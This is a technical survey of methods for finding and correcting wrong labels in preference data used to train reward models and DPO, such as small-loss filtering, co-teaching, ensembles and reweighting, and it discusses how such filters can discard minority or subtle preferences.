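They define the network's susceptibility as the average of these drops over training so far. In one illustration, they further trained two networks on a picture of a deer labeled "cat". The network previously trained on clean labels, which had 95% test accuracy, took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the one previously trained on data with 50% label noise, which had 58% test accuracy, took two.

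Across many networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated at 0.88 with the share of wrong training labels the network had fitted. Forouzesh and colleagues then selected networks with low susceptibility and high training accuracy. These networks averaged 76.2% accuracy on clean test images. Selecting networks by their actual fit to the correct and wrong labels gave an average of 77.9%. They report that the method also works with real labeling errors, including those in the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10.

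No published study appears to have tried this on reward models. A developer could take unlabeled response pairs, choose each winner by a coin toss and measure how much one training step lowers the loss. Large margins between the two responses' scores could distort the result, since the loss falls faster when the model is confidently wrong. If every margin grows from 0 to 3, the average squared gradient of the coin-toss loss with respect to the margin nearly doubles, even if the model has memorized nothing. Dividing each checkpoint's scores by a constant, chosen so that typical margins are the same size at every checkpoint, should remove most of this effect.

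The test would still miss errors that annotators share. It uses coin-toss labels to measure how firmly a model keeps the patterns it has learned, and a reward model that has learned to favor length could score as well as one that has learned to favor correct answers.

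## Can a model's training behaviour be used to find wrong preference labels?

Early stopping leaves the wrong labels in the dataset, but a developer can also use a partly trained reward model to look for them. The model should fit wrong labels worst, so the developer can drop or correct the labels it fits poorly. This finds many random errors but misses systematic errors that the model has already learned. Most researchers have tested their methods only on labels they flipped at random.

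### Small-loss selection

The basic method comes from image classification. For a reward model, small-loss selection works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the pairs for a short time.
2. Compute its loss on each pair. A Bradley-Terry loss above 0.69 means that the model ranks the pair against its label.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest losses and drop the rest. The share to drop is usually close to the estimated noise rate.
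4. Continue training on the remaining pairs, and repeat the selection for each batch or epoch.

If the developer computes the losses too early, the model's rankings are little better than guesses. If the developer waits too long, the model has memorized many wrong labels, so their losses are also low. The BERT noise detector of Tänzer and colleagues worked because BERT paused for several epochs between these two stages.

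Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 pairs have wrong labels, and an early model ranks the better response higher on 80% of pairs. The developer can drop every pair on which the model disagrees with the label, or flip those labels instead:

| Type of error | Wrong labels the model disputes | Right labels the model disputes | Noise rate after dropping | Noise rate after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 1,500 | 7.7% | 20% |
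| Shared | 500 | 1,500 | 25% | 35% |

If the errors are random, the model is as accurate on mislabeled pairs as on the others, so it disagrees with 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. Dropping all 3,500 pairs where the model and the label disagree leaves 6,500, of which 500 have wrong labels. Flipping those 3,500 labels instead corrects 2,000 and spoils 1,500, which leaves 2,000 wrong labels among 10,000. That 20% is the model's error rate, because flipping every label the model disagrees with replaces the annotators' labels with the model's predictions. Flipping therefore lowers the noise rate only if the model is more accurate than the labels, whereas dropping lowers it whenever the model is better than chance.

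In the second row, the annotators share an error, and the model has learned to reproduce 80% of the resulting wrong labels. Its predictions differ from wrong labels no more often than from right ones. Dropping the pairs where prediction and label differ removes a fifth of the data and leaves the noise rate at 25%, while flipping the labels on those pairs raises the noise rate.

Real errors probably fall in between. In HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues' model ranked 59% of likely errors and 29% of clean pairs against their labels. At these rates, if 25% of labels were wrong, dropping every pair ranked against its label would lower the noise rate to 16%, but flipping those labels would raise it to 32%.

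### Two models that filter for each other

A model that filters its own training data can make its mistakes permanent. In the example with random errors, the model misranks 2,000 pairs. It drops the 1,500 of these with correct labels, which could have corrected it, and keeps the 500 with wrong labels, which agree with its mistakes. An equally accurate second model that made its mistakes independently would keep 1,200 of the 1,500 correct labels and only 100 of the 500 wrong ones.

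This is the idea behind Collaborative Reward Modeling, which Zhang, Jing and colleagues propose in *Two Minds Better Than One*. It builds on Co-teaching, a 2018 method for image classifiers in which two networks exchange their low-loss examples.

They first checked whether high-loss pairs do any harm. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs, recorded the loss on each pair in each epoch, and formed three groups:

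- **Robust:** the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss.
- **Non-robust:** the half with the highest average loss.
- **Ambiguous:** the half whose loss varied most between epochs, which overlaps with both other groups.

They then trained a new reward model on each group and used it to train an assistant. GPT-4 compared the assistants' answers with reference answers. The assistant from the robust half won 40.7% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 64.3% on harmlessness, while the one from the full dataset won 32.0% and 40.3%. The assistants from the other two groups did worse than the full-dataset assistant on both. Some non-robust labels look plainly wrong. In one pair, the preferred response explains how to break into a neighbor's house and steal jewelry, and the rejected one doesn't help.

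The filter itself doesn't use these groups. It needs only the current loss, and each epoch goes like this:

1. Sort all the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, using the scores of one of the two models.
2. In each batch, have each model select the pairs on which its own loss is lowest. The models keep 80% of the batch, or 70% when the experimenters have flipped 40% of the labels.
3. Train each model on the pairs that the other one selected.

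The easy-to-hard order is there to keep the two models at a similar level, so that neither passes poor selections to the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with pairs of 3-billion-parameter Llama models, after flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Standard, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped | Collaborative, 0% / 20% / 40% flipped |
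|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 / 66.5 / 60.0 | 72.4 / 70.4 / 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 / 65.8 / 64.4 | 77.6 / 76.2 / 74.4 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 / 67.3 / 62.6 | 73.6 / 71.7 / 64.1 |
| Skywork | RewardBench | 83.9 / 69.4 / 60.6 | 86.2 / 78.8 / 69.4 |

The Skywork results are the clearest sign that the filter removes flipped labels. The gain from filtering is 2.3 points without flips and about 9 points with them. After training on HH-RLHF, the gain on RewardBench is slightly larger without flips (11.1 points) than with 40% flipped (9.9 points), so removing flips can't explain most of it. Without flips, nearly all of this gain comes from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 82.3%. HH-RLHF is mostly everyday conversations, and it isn't obvious why cleaner labels on those would help so much with reasoning.

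The team also tested simpler versions of the method. These are their RewardBench accuracies after training on HH-RLHF:

| Version | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| One model, easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Two models filtering for each other, no sorting | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
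| Full method | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The model that filtered its own data did worst of the four versions, which fits the argument about permanent mistakes, though it still beat standard training by 3 to 5 points. More surprisingly, sorting the pairs without dropping any gave about two thirds of the full gain. This may be because the pairs with suspect labels come last, when the learning rate has usually fallen, so they change the model less.

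Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models independently and combined their scores, but accuracy was only 68.8% without flips, so having two models was not enough by itself.

They also measured how well the loss identifies flipped labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, they took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss at the end of training. Of these, 83% were flipped under the full method and 78% under standard training. The 78% figure is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model can finish standard training without fitting most random errors. Dropping the high-loss pairs would lower the noise rate from 40% to about 15% using the standard model's losses, or about 11% using the collaborative models' losses. A single model's loss is therefore already a good detector of random flips, and adding a second model improves it modestly.

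The method depends only partly on learning order. In the first epoch, each model computes its loss on a pair before training on it, so the filter works as long as the models learn the shared preferences quickly. In later epochs, a model may have memorized some wrong labels that the other model kept, but it can't have memorized pairs that the other model always dropped.

Zhang and colleagues injected only random errors. Accuracy also improved in their runs without flipped labels, which still include any real errors in the datasets, but nobody checked which labels the filter had dropped. If both models learn the same annotator bias, neither will filter out the other's mislabeled pairs.

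### A vote of ten reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the average margin of their ten reward models to look for wrong labels. Averaging removes mistakes that depend on the order in which a model saw the data. If nine models were each right on 80% of pairs and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time, and flipping every label it contradicted would leave only 2% of labels wrong.

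Models trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes, so a vote among them is much less accurate than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, when Zhang and colleagues combined the scores of two independent models, accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than the standard model's.

A vote can still justify flipping labels if the developer flips only the most suspect ones. Judging by GPT-4's labels, flipping the pairs with the lowest average margins would correct about five labels for every one it made wrong, while flipping pairs with margins near zero would not help. This is presumably why flipping the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF's labels helped. For pairs with negative margins, Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which works like Cohere's soft labels.

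On the original validation labels, the standard reward model beat the models trained on corrected data. Its accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. On labels from GPT-4, the standard model's accuracy fluctuated, while the models trained on corrected data were steadier and better overall.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard model had overfitted to noise, but no model can predict random errors on pairs it has never seen. The standard model's advantage on the original labels more likely came from consistent habits of the crowdworkers, some of which the correction had removed. Whether those habits were errors depends on how much one trusts GPT-4.

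When GPT-4 Turbo judged assistants trained with these reward models, the correction made them clearly less harmful but only slightly more helpful.

The ten models had already trained on the pairs they judged, so the method works only if they have not memorized the wrong labels. Unlike most of the alternatives, it was tested on real labels from the start. The team says they also tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them unsuitable, because those methods usually assume that every example is equally likely to be mislabelled.

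### Alternating between training and filtering

In DPO, the assistant's own implicit rewards can be used to filter the preference pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains the assistant on the kept pairs, then computes the loss on every pair, drops the 20% with the highest losses, and repeats. A pair dropped in one round can return in the next.

They derive this from an optimization problem. Each pair gets a weight between 0 and 1, the weights must add up to 80% of the number of pairs, and the goal is to minimize the weighted loss. The best solution gives a weight of 1 to the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 to the rest, which is small-loss selection. Neither step can increase the weighted loss, so the procedure converges, but this doesn't guarantee that the pairs it keeps are labelled correctly.

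One of their theorems gives conditions under which the DPO loss separates clean pairs from flipped ones. Suppose people prefer the better response with probability P, and an experimenter flips a share η of the labels. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of P + (1 − 2P)η. For P = 60% and η = 30%, this is 54%. The model gives a correct label a probability of 54% and the flipped label on a similar pair 46%, so the flipped pair has a slightly higher loss. If each prediction can be off by 4 percentage points, the two losses may be equal. In general, the order is guaranteed only if every prediction is within δ of the best one, where

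δ < (1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

and P₁ and P₂ are the values of P for the clean pair and the flipped pair. For clear preferences, with P = 90%, the predictions can be off by up to 16 points. The theorem shows why errors on close pairs are so hard to find.

Liang and colleagues add a second term to the DPO loss, σ(−m), where m is the margin. They prove that this term separates clean from flipped pairs even if the model's predictions are off by almost 50 percentage points. The term is lowest when the model gives the better response a probability of 100%, so a prediction within 50 points of that only has to rank the pair correctly. A model that ranks both pairs correctly also gives the flipped one a higher DPO loss, so the contrast between the two losses is weaker than it sounds. Both fall as the margin grows, so for any given model they put all the pairs in the same order.

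The benefit of the new loss must therefore come from how it trains the model. Under DPO, a pair that the model ranks 3 points against its label has a gradient weight of 0.95, and a tied pair has 0.5. With the new loss, these weights are about 0.4 and 1.0. Training then pushes the model less towards fitting labels that strongly contradict its ranking, and more of those pairs keep a high loss.

This made the filter more accurate on TL;DR, the dataset of summaries. When Llama-2-7B trained with the new loss, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels, compared with about 34% when it trained with DPO. The DPO losses of clean and flipped pairs were closer together after the second epoch than after the first. That could be a sign of memorization, but the two measurements aren't directly comparable because Liang and colleagues used the model from the end of the first epoch as π_ref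 for the second measurement. The implicit rewards therefore left out everything the model had learned by then.

Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement. The figures below are win rates against an older OpenAI model, with Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback:

| Training method | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| New loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
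| New loss and filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

The paper calls filtering the most effective component, but at 40% flips the new loss added 3.7 points and filtering 1.7.

Always dropping a fifth of the data can also be a poor choice when the labels are good. In the *PLC-DPO* experiments on the Nectar-60k dataset, ROPO won only 26% of comparisons against ordinary DPO with no labels flipped, but 69% with 30% flipped. ROPO's filter depends on learning order because it uses losses on pairs the model has trained on, and these must be measured before the model fits the flipped labels. Apart from the runs on unmodified data, Liang and colleagues tested ROPO only on random flips.

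### Thresholds that change during training

A filter can also become stricter as the model learns. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, do this for simulated robots, and they explicitly base the method on the finding that networks learn general patterns before they fit noise. A model that processes images and text compares two clips of a robot and labels the one that better matches a written task. A reward model trains on these labels, and its loss on each one determines what happens next:

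- **Low loss:** keep the label.
- **Very high loss:** flip the label.
- **In between:** treat the label as uncertain, and ask people to judge as many of these pairs as the budget allows.

The lower threshold has a simple derivation. Suppose the loss on correctly labeled pairs is never more than ρ. The reward model then gives every right label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for a wrong one. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

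−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

For ρ = 0.2, this threshold is about 1.7, so the filter would flag any label to which the model gives a probability below 18%. Ghosh and colleagues estimate ρ from the largest loss among the pairs that passed the previous round of filtering. They add an allowance proportional to the spread of the losses, which shrinks as training goes on. Early on, the filter accepts most labels because the reward model has not yet learned enough to give them a low probability.

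The derivation works when the right answers are clear. A correctly labeled pair that is nearly a tie has a loss of about 0.69, which is also the threshold, so the filter can't separate right from wrong labels on such pairs.

On five robot manipulation tasks, the method matched or beat earlier ones with about half as many human labels. The label errors were real mistakes by a model, so the test was more realistic than one with random flips, but it did not include human errors. The system also used the human judgments to improve the model that produced the labels, so the overall results don't show how much the thresholds contributed. The human checks may be the most useful part when many labels share the same error, but people see only the uncertain pairs. If the reward model has learned the shared error, it will give those labels a low loss and nobody will check them.

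### Correcting and reweighting labels

Two methods from 2026 keep every pair and adjust its effect on training. *PLC-DPO* treats each label as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is correct, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. The weights depend on how far the pair's margin is above or below a running average of recent margins. A pair well above the average counts mostly as correctly labeled, one well below it counts mostly as reversed, and one near it gets more weight as a tie. The method starts with ordinary DPO and gradually adds the corrections, applying them most strongly to pairs whose weights clearly favor one possibility.

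Because the method measures margins against the recent average, it can give a pair a high flip weight even when the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. Suppose recent margins have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a margin of 0.2 is then 0.8 standard deviations below average. If the three possibilities start out equally likely and the method's two temperature settings are both 1, this pair gets a flip weight of 71%. Starting weights that favor the recorded label would reduce this effect.

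With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on unflipped pairs. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of them may have had wrong labels to begin with. The method may still help because a small flip weight only softens a label, much as label smoothing does, rather than reversing it.

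The experiments also give some idea of when the margins become informative. When the team removed both the initial period of ordinary DPO and the limit on uncertain corrections, the average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, the lowest of all the variants. With a larger model, they varied only the length of the initial period:

| Share of training before corrections start | Win rate against DPO |
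|---|---|
| 0% | 57.9% |
| 3% | 61.6% |
| 15% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 59.1% |

We would expect this pattern if early margins are unreliable and late corrections let the model train on the errors for too long. But each figure comes from one run, and results varied by several points between random seeds, so the peak at 15% could be chance.

*PLC-DPO* trains for one epoch, so the model usually hasn't trained on a pair when the method first assesses its label. The method depends on the model learning shared preferences quickly, but memorization matters little. In tests on real data, it won 56.5% of comparisons against DPO on HH-RLHF without added label flips. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was slightly higher when annotators disagreed (0.090) than when they were unanimous (0.081). On UltraFeedback, the flip weights predicted fairly well which labels conflicted with a separate reward model's preferences.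 Two models can share a bias, though, and according to the paper, the margins may mislead when the trained model and its reference model have the same systematic errors.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn how much weight each pair should get. Methods of this kind usually need a small set of labels known to be right. Qu and colleagues replace it with a consistency check:

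1. A small network gives each pair a weight, based on the difference and the sum of the two implicit rewards.
2. The assistant takes a trial training step with these weights.
3. The researchers translate some prompts into Chinese and back into English. If the assistant ranks two responses confidently on the original prompt, it should rank them the same way on the reworded one.
4. The small network changes its weights to favor the training pairs that improve this consistency.

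They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random in TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and report the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs. From these one can work out the share of the total weight that went to flipped pairs, which is comparable to a noise rate after filtering:

| Labels flipped | Flipped pairs' share of the weight, TL;DR | Flipped pairs' share of the weight, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
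| 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 24% |
| 40% | 33% | 39% |

The learned weights halved the effective noise rate in the easiest case and hardly changed it in the hardest. HH-RLHF already contains many labelling errors, so randomly flipping 40% of its labels may make them nearly random and leave little signal for learning the implicit rewards. A simpler rule, which weights each pair by the probability the model gives its label, did about as well in some settings. On TL;DR with 30% of labels flipped, the simpler rule won 61.5% of comparisons against DPO, and the learned weights won 61.1%. With 40% flipped, the learned weights were clearly better (61.1% versus 49.4%).

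Like *PLC-DPO*, this method depends on learning order, because both take their signal from the model's current rewards during a single epoch. Qu and colleagues tested it only on random flips. The consistency check would probably not reveal a shared error, because a model that has learned to favor longer responses will still favor them after the prompt is reworded.

### Comparing a label with similar examples

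A filter can also look for labels that contradict the model's scores for similar texts. Pan and colleagues, who estimated the noise rates of five datasets with Cleanlab, developed such a method, called SelectiveRM. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. The first collection consists of the responses with their recorded labels, and the second of the same responses with the reward model's predicted scores. The cost of matching response i with response j is

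C = (distance between their embeddings)² + loss between label i and prediction j

where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts have similar embeddings. If a label contradicts the predictions for all similar responses, every match for it is expensive. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match it anyway. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the data and leaves the most expensive labels out of that training step. The best share was close to one minus the noise rate, so a developer needs a reasonable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

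The embeddings come from a frozen model that doesn't change during training, so memorization can't erase that part of the signal. But the predictions come from the reward model, so the method still depends partly on that model learning systematic preferences before it memorizes annotator errors.

Pan and colleagues tested it on individual responses labeled high or low, after flipping some of the training labels. The table shows the mean squared error on unmodified test labels, where lower is better:

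| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| SelectiveRM without embeddings | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching did only slightly better than standard training. These experiments trained a small network on frozen embeddings for up to 600 epochs, whereas an ordinary reward model trains for one or two. The extra epochs may have given the networks time to fit flipped labels. SelectiveRM did much better, but comparing similar texts contributed only 10% to 16% of its improvement over standard training. Most of the improvement came from leaving out the labels that fit worst.

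Pan and colleagues assume that correct labels are more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones, and they acknowledge that this assumption fails if the errors follow a systematic pattern. If most annotators preferred replies with broken links, for example, similar replies would have the same wrong label. The method would then keep most of those wrong labels and could drop the few correct ones from annotators who had clicked the links.

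## Which correct preferences does such filtering throw away?

A filter that drops the labels a reward model fits worst also drops some correct ones. The model may fit a pair late because the label is wrong, but also because the responses differ only subtly, the case is rare, or the annotator holds a minority view. Better tests can save some of the subtle and rare pairs, but no test can identify a minority view if the dataset contains only anonymous choices.

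### A minority of 5%

Suppose 10,000 pairs each compare a detailed answer with a brief one. In one dataset, every annotator prefers the detailed answer, but 5% of the labels are misclicks. In another, nobody misclicks, but 5% of annotators prefer brief answers, and nothing in the prompts identifies the annotator. Both datasets have 9,500 labels for the detailed answer and 500 for the brief one, scattered at random.

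A reward model trained on either dataset settles at a margin of ln 19, or about 2.9. Its loss is 0.05 on the majority's labels and 3.0 on the minority's. Dropping the 5% of pairs with the highest loss therefore removes all 500 minority labels, which are errors in the first dataset but honest choices in the second. With more training, a model that correctly predicted a 95% majority will predict near-unanimity.

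The minority would have been outvoted even without the filter. The filter does more harm if the model could have learned when to make an exception. Suppose the 500 prompts all mention that the user is in a hurry. These pairs then share a weight, and in the toy model their margins return to zero after roughly 90 time units, compared with about 39,000 for a random flip. A filter that acts before the margins return to zero discards the whole group.

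Anonymous choices also hide how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which depends on how often each response would beat the others across all annotators. If 95% of people find a table slightly nicer (+1) and 5% use screen readers that garble it (−30), the table makes people worse off on average but still wins 95% of the votes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can be used to recover the average preference even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. The method assumes that people decide faster when they feel more strongly. With long responses, reading time could blur that signal.

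### Subtle differences

Many hard pairs have correct labels, as the experiments by Gao and colleagues with larger models suggest, but a filter can't reliably tell which close pairs have wrong ones. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the limit for one label per pair. Even if the true margin d is known, and a flip is as likely as not, the best guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability

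1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest annotator picks the response with the lower true reward 5% of the time when the true margin d is 3, and 45% of the time when d is 0.2. If 20% of labels are flipped, a label that contradicts a true margin below ln 4 (about 1.4) is more likely to be an honest choice than a flip.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* tests what to do with such pairs in UltraFeedback. It measures closeness by the gap between the ratings that language models gave the two responses. DPO worked worse on 5,000 pairs with small gaps than on 5,000 pairs with large ones. The paper's suggested explanation is that when two responses are similar, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

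The proposed method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from easy to hard. On the remaining 7,387 pairs, it trains the model to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. These are the win rates for Llama-3-8B, with Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO for comparison:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
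|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst on Arena-Hard, another set of test prompts. Its results were also sensitive to the cutoff. When about half the pairs went to supervised training, the length-corrected win rate fell to 3.8%, almost exactly the model's starting rate.

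The gain on AlpacaEval 2 shows that the preferred responses were worth imitating, but not that the model learned what made them better, because the supervised stage never uses the comparison. Training on the rejected responses might have worked nearly as well. A standard reward model outputs a score instead of text, so it can't learn from the pairs by imitation.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend dropping pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a reward model. They train a reward model on all the HH-RLHF pairs set aside for it, compute the absolute difference between its two scores for each pair, and train a new model on the pairs with the largest differences. Because the difference is absolute, this filter keeps pairs where the first model scores the rejected response far above the chosen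 one, which small-loss selection would drop first.

Training on the best 60% of pairs raised a Llama-2-7B assistant's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses from 80.1% to 89.8%. For Mistral-7B, training on the best half raised it from 64.3% to 75.0%. Random subsets helped much less or not at all. These are the best results from several subset sizes, so they somewhat overstate the benefit.

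However, the reward models' accuracy on test pairs hardly changed. They gave the test labels higher probabilities on average, which suggests larger margins. Larger margins strengthen the later reinforcement learning, which may explain part of the improvement. Performance usually fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data, and they suspect that the reward model had learned a "relatively simplified preference".

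Lin and colleagues' theory doesn't really support dropping the closest pairs. It measures how far the loss on a single label differs from the loss averaged over many annotators. For a pair with margin d, where people prefer the chosen response with probability p, the squared error is (1 − p)² × d². They average the two factors separately, although both depend on the margin. If the error is instead calculated for each pair, it is zero for a tie, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then falls.

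Their relabeling experiment is better evidence. GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest differences, but on less than half of pairs in the fifth with the smallest. GPT-4's judgments therefore gave little support to the labels on the closest pairs, though some of those labels may reflect distinctions that it missed.

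Another option is to judge each pair by whether training on it improves the model. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start with a small set of trusted pairs. They calculate how a slight change in each training pair's weight would affect the trained model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat. A hard pair can then get a high weight if increasing its weight lowers that loss.

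They trained reward models on about 155,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with trusted pairs from math, science and coding. Weighting the votes lowered loss on new pairs from those fields from 0.663, barely better than guessing (0.693), to 0.557. In a separate comparison, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept or dropped whole pairs. When they added votes from suspected bots, the weights on those votes fell. Learning the weights takes several training runs, but they did so with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and reused the weights for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

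Which correct preferences the method discards depends on who chose the trusted set. If the set contains no labels from people who prefer brief answers, training on pairs that express that preference won't reduce the loss on the set, and the method will probably treat those pairs much like the bots' votes.

### Rare cases

A reward model may treat a rare but correct preference as noise, as BERT did with rare types of name. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class or group might disappear entirely from a filtered dataset.

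How soon a network forgets an example may help distinguish rare cases from errors. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, use this procedure:

1. Split the data into two halves at random.
2. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label.
3. Continue training on the second half only.
4. Record when the network stops giving each first-half example its recorded label.

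The network forgets wrong labels quickly because the second half has many similar examples with the right label, but little in that half contradicts the rare examples, so it forgets those slowly.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed at random, forgetting time identified wrong labels with an AUC of 0.94. (AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one.) The time at which the network first learned an example for good reached only 0.74. The network's average confidence in the label during the first stage did as well as forgetting time, at 0.95.

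Filtering by forgetting time does seem to make mistakes that do less harm than those made by filtering by learning time. Removing the examples that the network learned last hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, whereas removing those it forgot first improved accuracy when there was label noise. In another test, learning time depended strongly on how rare an example's subgroup was, while forgetting time hardly did. Filtering by forgetting time also worked on movie reviews, where the ten quickly forgotten sentences that the paper lists all had wrong labels.

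Other tests track each example during a single training run. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a network's predictions usually disagree with a wrong label throughout training, but sometimes agree with the correct label of a hard example. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) uses changes in confidence to keep correctly labeled examples that filtering by loss would remove.

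No published study appears to have used forgetting to find wrong preference labels. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) comes close. It tracks individual preference pairs while a model trains by DPO on successive sets of preferences, but groups the pairs by margin, not by whether their labels are correct.

On preference data, the test would probably mistake two kinds of correct preferences for errors. A 5% minority view would again look like an error, because 95% of similar pairs in the second half would contradict it. Correct labels that go against a shortcut could also look wrong. Maini and colleagues' network soon forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, apparently because it relied on the background. A reward model that relies on length might just as quickly forget that a short answer was better.

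### Honest disagreement

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate mistakes from honest disagreement by asking the annotators. Four people labeled 500 sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, judging whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. They explained each label and, at least a month later, reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation.

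By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The other 749 were valid, an average of 1.5 per sentence pair, which means much of the disagreement was real.

Training behavior was a poor guide to which labels were errors. Ranking the labels by the average probability a small language model gave them during training, lowest first, had an average precision of 22.8%, compared with 14.7% for a random order. GPT-4, which saw the explanations, reached 31.3%, and counting how many of the four annotators had chosen each label reached 40.8%. Roughly half or more of the 100 labels ranked most suspicious by the methods based on training behavior were valid labels on sentence pairs with several valid answers, and a filter would have thrown these away. But using training behavior to break ties between labels with equal counts raised average precision to 50.4%, the best result.

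The same procedure may work less well for preferences, since Wu's experiment with swapped choices suggests that annotators would defend many of their own mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that some annotations express no underlying preference, so not every dissenting label reflects a view worth protecting.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel suspect pairs | New labels for part of the data | Rare and subtle preferences, if the new annotators are careful |
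| Keep several labels per pair | Several times the labeling budget | How divided people are on each pair |
| Use soft labels | Little, if a model supplies them | The balance of opinion, as far as the model has learned it |
| Model annotators separately | Annotator identities and many labels per person | Minority views, but also personal habits of error |

Relabeling the most suspect fifth of HH-RLHF once would take about 32,000 new labels. This would not protect the preferences of a 5% minority, because new annotators chosen at random would side with the majority on about 475 of the minority's 500 pairs. Asking the original annotators to review their choices could protect those preferences, but the two rounds in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes of annotator time per sentence pair.

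Collecting five labels for every HH-RLHF pair would require about 640,000 more labels. They would show which pairs are divisive, but would not distinguish the two datasets in the example with the 5% minority, because about 23% of pairs would get a split vote in both. Lin and colleagues calculate that measuring an evenly split opinion to within 10 percentage points takes about 97 labels.

The reward model also has to be able to represent disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model in *Diverging Preferences* was trained on every individual MultiPref label, but it separated divisive pairs from pairs annotators agreed on with an AUC of only 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict both an average score and a spread for each response, and it reached 0.62 without losing accuracy. Knowing which response won isn't enough to learn the spread, since a 70% majority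 can mean a small gap in average score with little disagreement or a large gap with a lot of disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) resolves this by adding two labels per response, each marking whether the response meets a certain level of quality.

Soft labels can preserve the balance of opinion without new annotation. A label of 0.95 on every pair in the example gives the same margin of 2.9 as the original votes. But if the labels come from a model that has mistaken a rare preference for noise, they will assign high probability to the wrong response.

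Annotator identities would easily distinguish random slips from a real minority preference in the example. If each annotator labels 20 pairs, random slips give a typical annotator one dissenting label, while with a real minority, 5% of annotators dissent on all 20 and the others never do. But major public preference datasets have one annotator per pair or merge several labels into one, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out.

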